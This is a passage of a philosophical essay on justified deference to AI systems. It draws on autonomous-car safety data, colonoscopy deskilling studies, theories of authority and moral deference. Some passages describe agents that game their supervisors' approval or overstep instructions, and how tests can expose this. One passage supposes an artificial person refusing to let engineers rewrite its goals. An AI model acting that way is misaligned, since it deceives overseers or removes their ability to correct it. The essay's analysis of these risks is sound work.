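The comparison took some judgement, because companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and counted only the 22 per cent they judged serious enough. Other researchers might have chosen a different threshold. But Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if the researchers had left out about two thirds of the Waymo crashes that belonged in the count, which seems unlikely.

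They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not. A passenger in another company's car might be just as safe, but by Raz's standard neither she nor anyone else outside the company can know it.

Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over more than 220 million miles to the end of March. Waymo's running totals to June put the reduction at 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they point the same way as the independent study.

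Rare disasters are harder to rule out. In the driver's case, the risk of a fatal failure had to stay below about 1 in 20,000 over a thousand drives, or 1 in 20 million per drive. If something hasn't happened in n trials, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. The driver would therefore need some 60 million drives without a fatal failure to be that confident that the risk was low enough. She couldn't make that many in her lifetime, but the users of a popular app could together make them fairly quickly.

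A pooled record like this helps her only if the other drives resemble hers in software, roads and weather. Even Waymo's record is weaker on this point than the totals suggest, since the independent figures describe cars on the road between 2021 and 2024. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, may have no stable task. Suppose an agent has booked 10,000 business trips without a mistake, and its owner then asks it to renegotiate her mortgage. The bookings are excellent evidence of how reliably it books trips, but nobody can work out from them how often it will go wrong with the mortgage, where it will encounter new documents, people and incentives to cut corners.

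### Tests before use and evidence about aims

Testing can fill some of the gap, because testers don't have to wait for a situation to arise. Engineers can flood a simulated road ten thousand times and see where the app sends people. But they can test only the situations they think of, and a system may do better in a trial than in ordinary use.

That seems to have happened with software that marks suspected polyps while a doctor examines a patient's colon. Randomised trials suggested that it would help doctors find more polyps, but later studies of everyday practice cast doubt on this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. With the software, the less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 39.5 per cent of examinations, up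 from 31.9 per cent. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly. A hospital that relied on the early trials could easily have overestimated how much the software would help its senior staff.

Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an agent which learns what its supervisor will accept has learned about the supervisor, not the task. An agent trying to do the work well and one trying to get its work approved will behave differently only where the supervisor can't tell good work from bad. A long record of approved work therefore doesn't show which kind she has, and she needs evidence about what the agent is aiming at.

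One way to test an agent's reliability is to watch what it does when it could get a better result by overstepping its instructions. Testers can arrange this, for example by asking an agent to write a report and leaving within its reach a confidential file that would improve the report. If the agent opens the file, its owner learns that it will overstep its instructions, which she could not have learned from any number of good reports. If it leaves the file alone, she learns less, because an agent that works for approval would also leave it alone whenever it expected someone to check.

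Lumbroso notes that the problem grows when agents supervise other agents with a person somewhere at the top. Each agent then does what it expects its supervisor to accept, and errors build up from layer to layer without anyone noticing. Until there is better evidence about an agent's aims, its good record justifies deferring to it only for the kind of work it did, and with the kind of access it had, when it earned that record.

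Lumbroso suggests another way to get such evidence, by requiring agents to say what would have changed their decision. Suppose an agent combining two versions of a program reports that it kept the newer one because the older one still referred to a component the team had removed. Someone else can check whether that is true, and can also change the circumstances to see whether the agent decides differently. Lumbroso acknowledges that this doesn't reveal what the agent "really" computed. His examples also come from his own projects, not controlled experiments. Still, an agent can give a false reason as easily as a true one, and reasons of this form at least give people a chance to catch the false ones.

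### Losing the ability to do without it

Even good evidence about a system can go out of date because the people who rely on the system change. Some data, again from colonoscopy, now support Lange's worry about experts losing their skills.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detecting software. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

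The study was observational, so other changes during the same period may have affected its results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions the season, the mix of patients and general trends as possibilities. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

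Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it. The Norwegian doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. Experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used it and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Among less experienced doctors the figure rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal.

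The two results conflict less than they appear to. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the software in their other examinations, while Pedersen and colleagues tested theirs after they had stopped using it. Doctors might become somewhat less attentive while they have help and recover afterwards. The Norwegian study is also less reassuring than its headline result. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. And since the software had not helped those doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied on it much.

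So skilled people could plausibly get worse while they defer, but there is no good evidence yet that the loss is permanent. Even a temporary loss matters, because someone may need the skill at short notice when the system fails.

### Alternatives, shared failures and gradual disempowerment

People can also lose their alternatives to the system. If everyone in a district uses the app, the council may stop replacing its road signs, and the local radio station may drop its flood reports because nobody listens to them. Each decision is sensible, but together they leave a driver who no longer trusts the app with nothing else to consult, however good her own judgement is.

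When many people defer to the same system, their errors also coincide. Suppose 1,000 people drive home one night, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of choosing badly. About 100 of them will get into trouble. If they all follow one system that misleads everyone on 3 per cent of nights, the average falls to 30 a night, but about once a month all 1,000 get into trouble together. A rescue service that can cope with 100 stranded cars may not cope with 1,000. So although each driver has good reason to follow the system, the district has reason to prefer that some of them use a different one.

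In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI system. These institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI systems take over more of that work, the institutions have less need to respond to people.

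In the valley where the farmers let a machine allot the water, this might take twenty years. The farmers save time every summer and quarrel less. But they stop meeting, the last person who could work the sluice by hand retires, and the company that runs the machine no longer has to explain itself to anyone. There was no single summer in which they should have refused. The instrumental argument has trouble with a case like this because it justifies deference one range of decisions at a time, and the harm comes from all the deference combined.

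*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because people who are losing their incomes and their say might strike, sue or change the law, and any of these could slow the process. How likely that is depends on whether they notice in time and still have something to go back to. The farmers could probably recover control after three years but might not know how to begin after twenty.

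Someone might also reply that nearly everyone already depends on systems they couldn't replace. Few people who live in cities could find clean water if the taps ran dry, and it would be odd to say that they therefore aren't justified in drinking tap water. But the engineers who run the waterworks drink the same water and have to live among their customers, and other people know how to do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which fewer and fewer people hold such positions. Their argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, so it can't show that any particular act of deference is a mistake, but it does give people a reason to count the loss of alternatives as a disadvantage from the start.

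### When the case for deferring lapses

If protection is what justifies deference, people should stop deferring when they no longer have good grounds to expect protection. One mistake usually isn't reason enough to stop. A system that gets 3 decisions in 100 wrong will make some mistakes, and a person who abandons it after the first will go back to getting 10 in 100 wrong. Eight mistakes in 100 decisions would be a much stronger reason, since a system with a true error rate of 3 per cent would do that badly only about one time in a hundred. Some single events are also reason enough. If an agent that handles a firm's invoices reads the directors' email without permission, its accuracy with invoices hardly matters.

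The case for deferring to a system can also lapse when the task changes, even if the system works as well as before. A navigation app that treats empty roads as fast ones is useful in heavy traffic, but during a wildfire it might send drivers towards the flames, where the roads are empty because everyone else has left. A software update also raises the question of whether the case still holds, because the record of reliability comes from the old version. Discarding that record after every small revision would be absurd, so someone has to judge which changes matter.

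People may lose the means to check whether a system is still reliable. If Waymo stopped publishing its mileage, its cars wouldn't immediately become less safe, and passengers could reasonably go on using them for a while. But with each new city and update, the old figures would become a weaker guide to the cars' safety. A human supervisor doesn't always solve the problem. Lumbroso notes that some coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. IIHS warns that drivers supervising partly automated cars can tire of watching, and that many trust the technology too much.

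Losing the ability to stop is different, because it needn't make the system less reliable. A patient under anaesthetic can't stop her surgeon, and nobody thinks she was wrong to consent. But her operation lasts a few hours, and other people in the room can intervene. If people defer to an AI system with no end date and nobody able to intervene, they need to be confident about every later version of the system and every task someone may give it, and no record or test could support that confidence.

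A defender of the instrumental account might ask what people should do if they have no better alternative left. If the app has got worse but the driver's own sense of the roads has got even worse, she will do better to keep following the app. But she no longer has practical security, which is dependable protection, so she should buy a map to give herself another way to navigate.

Keeping an alternative to the system means accepting more errors. If the person in the earlier example made 50 of her 1,000 decisions herself to stay in practice, she would add three or four errors to the system's 30. A driver who risks only an occasional delay can easily accept that. In a hospital, the extra errors would harm patients, and the practice might not be enough to maintain the doctors' skills. In the three months after the software arrived, the Polish doctors each did about 34 colonoscopies without it,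 and they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than they had before.

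## Whether such deference is obedience to an authority

Suppose a hospital has tested its diagnostic system properly and keeps its doctors in practice. The system analyses the test results of a patient with chest pain and displays an instruction to scan him for a blood clot in the lung. The doctor on duty thinks he has pulled a muscle, but she knows the system is usually right when they disagree, so she has good reason to order the scan. If she doesn't order it, has she disobeyed anyone?

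If a good reason to follow a system were also a duty to obey it, the instrumental account would imply that any machine that protected people well enough had a right to their obedience. This is hard to believe, since such a machine may have no more moral standing than a chess engine.

### Darwall's retirement-fund expert

Darwall argues that having good reason to follow someone's directives does not create a duty to obey them, even when the one giving them is a person. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) reproduces an example from a 2010 paper by Darwall. In it, Darwall has prudential reasons to provide for his retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or anyone else. He would do best to follow a financial expert's directives, and no value in choosing for himself outweighs this. He even stipulates that he would do better by treating the expert as his boss, entitled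 to tell him to invest, and not just as a source of good advice.

So the case satisfies Raz's normal justification thesis. But if Darwall spends the money on a boat, he is foolish without disobeying anyone, and the expert has no complaint against him. This is awkward for Raz in particular, because he holds that exercising authority always involves appealing to a duty to obey.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) says that Raz's thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. For example, if someone offers a driver £1,000 to believe that a road is clear, she has a reason to want the belief, but the money isn't evidence about the road. Likewise, the benefits of treating the expert as a boss give us a reason to do so but don't make her a boss. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, mention a parallel in Darwall's criticism of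 John Stuart Mill. Darwall thinks that even if protecting certain rights would produce the most benefit, this wouldn't show that people have those rights.

The expert lacks the standing to hold her client accountable. Darwall defines practical authority, valid demands and responsibility to someone in terms of one another. He argues that a conclusion that includes any of these concepts cannot follow from premises that include none of them. "You would do better if you followed me" includes none of them, so it entails nothing about what you owe me.

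Darwall's slogan, "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable", goes further. It seems to threaten the instrumental account directly, since on that account people should let a system's decision replace their own reasons. Star and Delmas discuss his example of an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. It may be best for the owner to treat the order as binding, but Darwall denies that the owner has a pre-emptive reason to get up. Hiring a person to stand by the bed and give the same order would not create one.

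Darwall did allow, though, that someone could coherently treat the rule against stepping on feet as pre-emptive while denying that he answered to anyone for following it. This is possible if someone can treat a reason as pre-emptive without its being so. The sleeper can sensibly adopt a policy of getting up when the alarm sounds, without reopening the question each morning, because he knows he is likely to decide badly at seven o'clock. The instrumental account needs only policies of this kind. Raz's own theory also allows for them. Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* lists deference to an expert's advice among the many things Raz used exclusionary reasons to explain.

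### Raz's reply and the two bridges

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the financial expert has no practical authority, but denied that she is a counterexample. McBride quotes him as saying that she has epistemic authority. Her client should believe that if he is to invest in a pension fund, it should be the one she named, because she is an expert and that is her opinion. But once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so she no longer passes the test.

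Raz concluded from this that, in general, the normal justification thesis isn't met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it represents an expert's view of what is good to do, and that view does not depend on the expert's giving the instruction. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, quotes Raz's next point, that expertise is still relevant to practical authority, but only when it is mixed with other considerations, such as a need for coordination or for making an indeterminate boundary definite.

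The doctor's case is much like the pension client's. Before the system displayed its instruction, she didn't know that her patient needed a scan. If she now believes he does, she agrees with the instruction and can order the scan simply because he probably has a clot, so a duty to obey the system would add nothing.

The doctor has taken over the system's conclusion without its grounds, so it may seem too quick to say that she now knows what the system "knows". If a new blood result arrives, she can't tell whether the conclusion still holds and has to consult the system again. McBride's reading allows for this, because an expert can be ahead on each new question and lose that lead by answering it. The doctor could therefore depend on the system every night for years without it ever gaining authority over her.

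McBride also notices that Raz's expert makes only a conditional claim. She would have to know a great deal about the rest of her client's life to tell him outright that he should invest in a pension. Similarly, a diagnostic system may correctly predict that an operation would give a patient the best chance of living another ten years, but whether he should have it depends on what he wants from those years and what he would give up for them.

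A traffic system can coordinate many people's actions, which neither the expert nor the diagnostic system does. Suppose a river is rising and 3,000 cars have to leave a town within an hour over two bridges, each of which can carry 1,500 cars an hour. The council's AI traffic system directs half the drivers to the north bridge and half to the south. If 300 of the drivers directed north go south because the queue looks shorter, 300 cars will still be waiting at the south bridge when the hour is up, and the north bridge will have been empty for twelve minutes.

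Before the system issued its instructions, there was no right bridge for a particular driver to take. Either would do, as long as the other drivers divided up properly. The north bridge became right for her partly because the system sent her there and sent someone else south. Raz makes an exception for cases like this, where an instruction is correct partly because someone gives it.

A driver who accepts the instruction ends up knowing which bridge to take, just as the pension client ends up knowing which fund to choose. McBride doesn't explain why this knowledge undermines the expert's authority but not the traffic authority's. The likely reason is that if the expert withdrew her instruction, her fund would still be the best one, and her client could still know that. If the traffic authority cancelled its instruction, the driver would no longer have anything to know, because her knowledge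 depends on the instruction continuing to settle the matter for her and for everyone else.

The traffic system doesn't even have to be an expert. If it tossed a coin for each driver, it would usually come within about 55 cars of sending 1,500 to each bridge. This is a small problem for Peter's view that a legitimate authority on Raz's theory must have expertise or be ready to defer to it. She imagines a flight attendant who panics and yells random instructions that happen to empty the plane efficiently, and denies that he has legitimate authority. But random instructions to drivers could work reliably, and the council could know that they would. The people who choose the method can have the knowledge Peter requires, even if the device that applies it has none.

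### What would make a machine the boss

David Estlund states the general objection in a line Peter quotes from *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert-boss fallacy. Peter points out that expertise might still be necessary for authority, or might have nothing to do with it. She interprets Raz as holding the first view and Darwall the second, while she argues that expertise can be a ground of authority without being necessary. None of them thinks that being right is enough. Estlund's question therefore applies to the diagnostic system even if it never makes a mistake. It also applies to the traffic system, because working out a good way to divide the cars does not entitle anyone to order people onto bridges.

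Star and Delmas resist the question. They think practical authority is just authority over action, as opposed to belief, and that the basic problem is when outside directives can properly bind a person. On this "minimalist" view, even an alarm clock might have authority if it reliably issues directives that help its owner do what he already has reason to do. They ask readers to imagine a man who has hired a life coach to improve his discipline. If he ignores the coach's order to get up at seven, we can criticise him as imprudent, whether or not we would blame him morally. They suspect people hesitate to grant the coach authority because we rarely know what is best for another adult. When a stranger shouts that the ice is giving way under your feet, that doubt disappears and the warning seems authoritative.

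Star and Delmas also consider a stranger who has secretly collected highly accurate information about you and now gives you a directive that could change your life. Most people would deny that he has authority over you, though they might grant it to a coach you had hired to do the same research. A follower of Darwall would say the difference lies in the contract. Star and Delmas reply that Raz can explain it by what you know, since you have good grounds to trust your coach and none to trust the stranger.

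We can separate these explanations by changing the case. Suppose you know that independent auditors have checked the stranger's advice to thousands of people and found it excellent, but you have never agreed to anything. You now have good reason to do as he says, but if you don't, it would be strange for him to demand an explanation. Star and Delmas seem right about the reason, and Darwall about the demand. If so, the minimalist view does little to show that following a machine is obedience. Star and Delmas hold that another person's pain gives rise to a directive. If we use the word that broadly, a flooded road also gives rise to a directive to turn round. When we call an app an authority in that sense, we mean little more than that people have reason to do what it displays.

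Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, asks what would entitle anyone to demand deference. A command puts one person above another and requires her to make herself vulnerable to his judgement, so Adams thinks conditions must apply to the one who commands as well as to the one who obeys. There are four:

- *Duty.* The subject already has a duty weighty enough to defeat her right to decide for herself.
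- *Precedence.* She is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commands than by following her own judgement.
- *Acceptance.* The authority understands and accepts the responsibility that comes with commanding.
- *Trustworthiness.* The authority is competent, and committed to the right reasons, to a degree that matches how vulnerable the subject becomes.

The duty condition rules out the retirement-fund expert's having authority over her client, since the client has no duty to invest. The doctor has a duty to care for her patient properly, so someone could have authority over how she does it. But the patient usually has no duty to accept treatment, so nobody has the authority to order him to, however much better the system is at assessing his lungs. The drivers at the bridges do have a relevant duty not to endanger one another.

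In Adams's main example, you are hiking far from help with a friend who is a doctor, and you find some badly injured strangers. You must do what she says, because people's lives are at stake and she is competent and well-meaning. Now suppose you are alone, with a medical app on your phone that gives the same instructions and has an equally good record. You have much the same reason to follow them, but nobody has taken responsibility for what you do. If your friend's instruction kills one of the strangers, she has to answer for it, because she chose what you would do and ruled out the alternatives. If the app's instruction does, its developers may have to answer for it later, but they may also have required you to accept a notice disclaiming responsibility.

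The acceptance condition requires more than displaying a message that accepts responsibility. An authority has to appreciate the burdens its commands place on the people under it and consider their vulnerability when deciding whether to command at all. Whether any AI system does this is disputed. Adams doesn't require an authority to have human feelings, however. He thinks institutions, which have none, can be committed to the right reasons through their design, for example through constitutions, published justifications and ways of holding officials to account. Engineers could add logs and an appeals procedure to the traffic system, but someone has to read the logs and hear the appeals, so it would be more natural to attribute the acceptance to the council, with the system as one of its parts.

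### Who is wronged when someone ignores the instruction

If the doctor had a duty to obey the system, someone should have a complaint when she disobeys it. In chapter 25 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes warned that people confuse commands with counsel because both come in the imperative. "Do this" is a command if the speaker expects his will to be reason enough, and counsel if he argues from the benefit to the person he is addressing. Hobbes thought a command can oblige someone who has covenanted to obey, but counsel can't oblige anyone, because the person who ignores it harms only himself.

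That fits the pension client and a man who ignores his health app's instruction to see a dentist. Neither wrongs anyone. If the pension client had children to support, the children might have a complaint, but it would be about his failure to support them, not about his disobeying an expert.

The system's instruction to the doctor looks like counsel, since the system has no claim on her obedience. But ignoring it would harm her patient rather than her, so Hobbes's reason for thinking that counsel never obliges doesn't apply to her. She owes the patient competent care. If she dismisses a strong warning for no good reason and the clot kills him, she has wronged him. Peter argues that people can be accountable for their beliefs as well as their actions, and can rightly be blamed for believing something against evidence that is readily available to them. The system has given the doctor such evidence.

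Her colleagues may also have a claim on her. Darwall notes that reason requires people not to contradict themselves, though ordinarily no one has the standing to demand this of them. Two people trying to work something out together do have that standing, because they have taken on a common goal. Similarly, the nurse treating the patient with the doctor can demand that she take the warning seriously, though a passing visitor with the same information probably couldn't.

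A driver who switches bridges for no good reason wrongs the people left behind when the water arrives, whether or not the council has any authority. If a private company's app had divided the cars and everyone else was relying on the division, a driver who upset it to save herself a few minutes would wrong the others in much the same way. But if most drivers were ignoring the system, there would be no division to upset, and she might do better to take whichever bridge was clear.

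An institution can be wronged separately from the people it protects. Suppose the hospital requires doctors to order a scan whenever the system recommends one. The doctor refuses because she has found a fresh bruise the system had no record of, and she turns out to be right. Her patient has no complaint, but the hospital might, because she agreed to follow its rules when she took the job, and some of those rules are useful only if doctors don't make exceptions for themselves. Hobbes allowed for this when he wrote that counsel takes on the nature of a command if someone covenants to follow it.

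None of these complaints belongs to the system, even on the minimalist view, which might allow it authority but doesn't require anyone to blame those who ignore it. That would probably remain true if the system had moral standing. People could then wrong it, perhaps by damaging it for fun. But a doctor who carefully considers a human colleague's diagnosis and rejects it hasn't wronged the colleague, and it is hard to see why a machine would have a stronger claim.

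### Authority borrowed from people

Any duty to obey, then, comes from an institution such as the hospital or the council. A machine can convey an institution's orders without having any authority of its own, as a traffic light does. Hobbes's account of representation helps explain how.

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls a representative an "actor" and the one who owns the representative's words and actions an "author". An actor has authority when someone with the right to do an act commissions him to do it. Inanimate things can also have representatives, as when a rector, master or overseer acts for a church, hospital or bridge. But such things can't be authors, so they can't give their representatives authority. The people who own or govern them must give it instead. They can do so only under a civil government that can establish such rights.

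It follows that nobody can speak on the authority of an AI system. An engineer who tells a driver that "the system requires" her to go north is either speaking for the council or giving advice. Hobbes's examples involve people acting for things, whereas here a thing issues instructions on behalf of people, but his idea of owning another's words still applies. If the council orders drivers to take whichever bridge the system assigns them, the council owns those assignments in advance, including ones no official has seen, so a driver who disobeys one is disobeying the council.

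Raz's theory may seem to rule this out. According to a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2010), Raz holds that an authoritative directive must express someone's view about what ought to be done, and no one at the council has a view about this particular car. But according to Adams, an official who stamps an order by accident may still have issued an order, because the relevant intention belongs to the institution and depends on its rules. The council does hold the view that drivers should go where the system sends them.

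An AI system that gets its authority from an institution can have no more authority than the institution has. A hospital can direct its staff but not its patients, so the same output may be an order to a doctor and only advice to a patient. A navigation company has no authority over drivers, so neither does its app. Even a council may lack the authority it claims, depending on what it owes the people it governs. Adams thinks that people may still have to act as such a body directs, and gives the example of laws on storing industrial chemicals. Even if the government has no real authority, a factory owner should follow these laws where they are a good guide to safe storage, because of what he owes the people who live nearby.

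A commission also has limits. Hobbes held that an author isn't bound by what an actor does beyond the authority the actor was given. If the council authorised its system only to assign bridges, and the system began telling drivers to abandon their cars and walk, the drivers might have good reason to listen, but the council wouldn't have ordered them to walk. Such limits are harder to state for an AI system that may give instructions nobody foresaw than for a traffic light, which can show only a few signals. The council can avoid this problem by accepting every instruction as its own in advance only if it is willing to answer for all of them.

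Hobbes wrote that anyone who makes an agreement with a representative without knowing what authority he has does so at his own peril. Drivers are in a similar position when a screen shows "Take the north bridge" without indicating whether this is the council's order or a company's suggestion. They may owe the council obedience even when they can see a quicker way out, but they owe the company nothing, though they should still think about who else is trying to cross.

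## Deferring because an AI system deserves respect

The drivers at the two bridges may owe obedience to the council and care to one another, but they owe the traffic system nothing. A defender of the respect-based account can reply that they owe it nothing only because it is a simple machine. If it could suffer, make its own choices or judge what is right better than people do, they would have to treat it very differently, and perhaps defer to it as well.

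There are four ways to develop this reply. Each needs one premise about the AI system's features and another that connects those features to deference.

| Ground for respect | Premise about the AI system | Premise about deference |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Things can go well or badly for it | If people can harm something, they should let its decisions settle what they do |
| Rational agency | It can set its own ends and act on reasons | People should act on a rational agent's choices in place of their own |
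| Moral judgement | It judges right and wrong better than its users do | People should follow whoever judges right and wrong better |
| Higher status | Its claims outweigh a person's | A being of lower status should defer to one of higher status |

The premises about AI are all uncertain, but it helps to grant them at first. If a premise about deference is false even for a system that clearly has the relevant property, the argument fails whatever scientists learn about AI.

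### The neighbour and the patient

If an AI system could suffer, people would have strong reason to avoid hurting it. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes a simple utilitarian view on which a system capable of human levels of pleasure and pain deserves as much consideration as a human being. But considering something's interests is different from following its decisions, as the case of the infant showed.

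The best reply is that a creature often knows better than anyone else what is hurting it. A dog that pulls away from hot pavement gives its owner a good reason to walk on the grass, because it feels heat that she can't feel through her shoes. An AI system that showed distress whenever people gave it a certain kind of work might deserve the same attention. Such reactions are good evidence of how the dog or the AI system is faring, but they aren't a reason to let it decide other matters, such as where the dog's owner lives.

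Rational agency is a more promising ground, because agents make decisions that other people can accept or reject. On the Kantian views that Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss alongside utilitarianism, moral status rests on a higher cognitive capacity, such as the ability to make autonomous choices. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) develop a version of this view from John Rawls's political philosophy. For Rawls, a person is anyone with two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to keep them, and the second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. So a system with no inner life could in principle be a person, with claims as valid as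 anyone's.

If your neighbour is about to paint her house orange, you should leave her to it, even if you think she will regret it and you know more about paint than she does. But you have no reason to comply if she tells you to paint your own house orange, though she is no less a person.

The patient who refuses treatment is a harder case, because his doctor really does defer to him. She is convinced that an operation would save his life. He understands this but refuses, and she follows his decision rather than her own judgement. She defers because the decision about his body is his, even though she may think he is making a terrible mistake. The instrumental account can't easily explain this, because deferring makes the patient less safe. The respect-based account can, so it is right about at least one important kind of deference. But she could ignore him if he told her to refuse an operation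 she needed herself.

An artificial person would presumably have a similar claim over its own affairs. Perhaps it could refuse to let engineers rewrite its goals, and they might have to accept its refusal even if they thought it unwise. But the driver's route home is her affair, not the app's. Respect for rational agency gives her a reason to keep the decision, because she is a rational agent too. If agency alone were enough to make others follow an agent's choices, she and the app would each have to follow the other's, and neither would have any choice to follow.

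Some decisions belong to several people. Rawls treats persons as equal members of society in questions of political justice, so artificial persons might be entitled to a say in whether a town builds a flood wall. A human citizen who lost the vote might then have to accept the result. But she would be deferring to the vote rather than to the artificial citizens, who would have to do the same when they lost. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that human and artificial persons could have identical rights, partly because their forms of personal identity differ so much. If each copy had a vote, for example, an artificial citizen that could copy itself a million times before an election could decide the result.

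### The wise friend

A wise friend, unlike the neighbour or the patient, has to know better than you about some things, and people sometimes let such a friend settle questions about their own lives. Suppose a man promised years ago never to move his mother into a home. She now has dementia and has started to leave the gas on and wander out at night, and he can't decide whether the promise still binds him. If it makes sense for him to defer to a wise friend, and an AI system judges such matters even better than she does, deferring to the system seems to make at least as much sense.

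Many philosophers would be uneasy about either. The man can take his friend's word for how often people with dementia get lost, but whether he may break his promise is a moral question. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim passed on without reasons "pure moral testimony". She thinks a person who relies on it will usually lack moral understanding, a set of abilities that includes following an explanation of why an action is right, giving one in her own words and working out what the same reasons imply in a slightly different case.

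If the man moves his mother only because his friend told him to, on Hills's view he does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, so his action lacks moral worth. He also wouldn't know whether the promise was binding again if, for example, a new drug stopped his mother wandering.

In 2011, Sarah McGrath presented this unease as a puzzle for moral realists. They think there are moral facts, so they have to explain why it seems odd to defer to experts about those facts when people readily defer to experts about other facts. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, answer that moral deference seems suspicious because it is suspicious to defer to a peer, someone no better placed than oneself. If they are right, the unease should fade once people know that an AI system is better than they are at moral questions. On Hills's view it wouldn't,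 because the man still wouldn't understand why he should move his mother, however good the system was.

Neither explanation depends on the adviser's moral standing. Hills's worry is the same whether the man relies on a friend or an app, and Davia and Palmira's depends only on who knows better. So these objections can't show that deferring to a machine about morality would become acceptable if the machine were a person.

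In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, the best-known defence of the practice, Enoch (2014) argues that people are morally required, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If the man is more likely to wrong his mother by trusting his own judgement than by deferring to a better judge, he may defer, and doing so may be admirable or even obligatory. This seems right. His mother will suffer if he gets it wrong, so it would be self-indulgent of him to insist on working it out alone.

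Enoch still finds something fishy about moral deference, and he traces this to the emotions that go with moral judgements. A good son responds to his mother's fear and to the promise he made her, not just to the fact that one option is right. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence in moral matters, which would include verdicts that an AI system gave without reasons.

His argument is probably the best one for following an AI system that judges well, but it supports the instrumental account. The man defers to avoid wronging his mother, and the adviser matters only as a means of doing that. If his friend had died and left a notebook of advice for various situations, including this one, he would have nearly as much reason to follow the notebook as he had to follow her, though nobody can wrong a notebook. He would have the same reason if a stranger with equally good judgement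 had written it. It was sensible to let his friend decide because her judgement was accurate, although she also deserved his esteem.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell also allows that the risk of doing something impermissible might almost always outweigh whatever people lose by deferring.

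Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, proposes a presumption against moral deference that stronger reasons can override. He also separates forming a moral belief on someone's word from keeping it for years on that basis alone. The man can reasonably do as his adviser says if he has to decide tonight, but something has gone wrong if he can still give no better reason in twenty years. This distinction matters more with AI systems than with friends, because a friend eventually gets tired of being asked, while someone who can get an AI's answer to any moral question in seconds may never need to think about one.

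### How people rate AI moral advice

Enoch's argument applies to an AI system only if following its advice actually makes people less likely to act wrongly. In several studies, people rated such advice highly.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write its own replies in his style, and divided 642 people into three groups.

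| What participants saw | Share of dilemmas in which they preferred AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without their sources | 53.7% |

In an earlier pilot, a small panel of academics and clergy who didn't know which reply was which chose GPT-4's in 55.5 per cent of comparisons, which was not significantly different from half.

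The last two groups read the same replies, so the labels alone lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. A defender of the respect-based account might cite this as evidence that people care what their adviser is. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* also suggests that people may hesitate to entrust moral decisions to a system they think cannot fully think or feel. But this evidence describes people's attitudes without showing that they are justified. The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is harder to interpret because, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, they asked the first group which adviser they would prefer and the others which reply was more useful.

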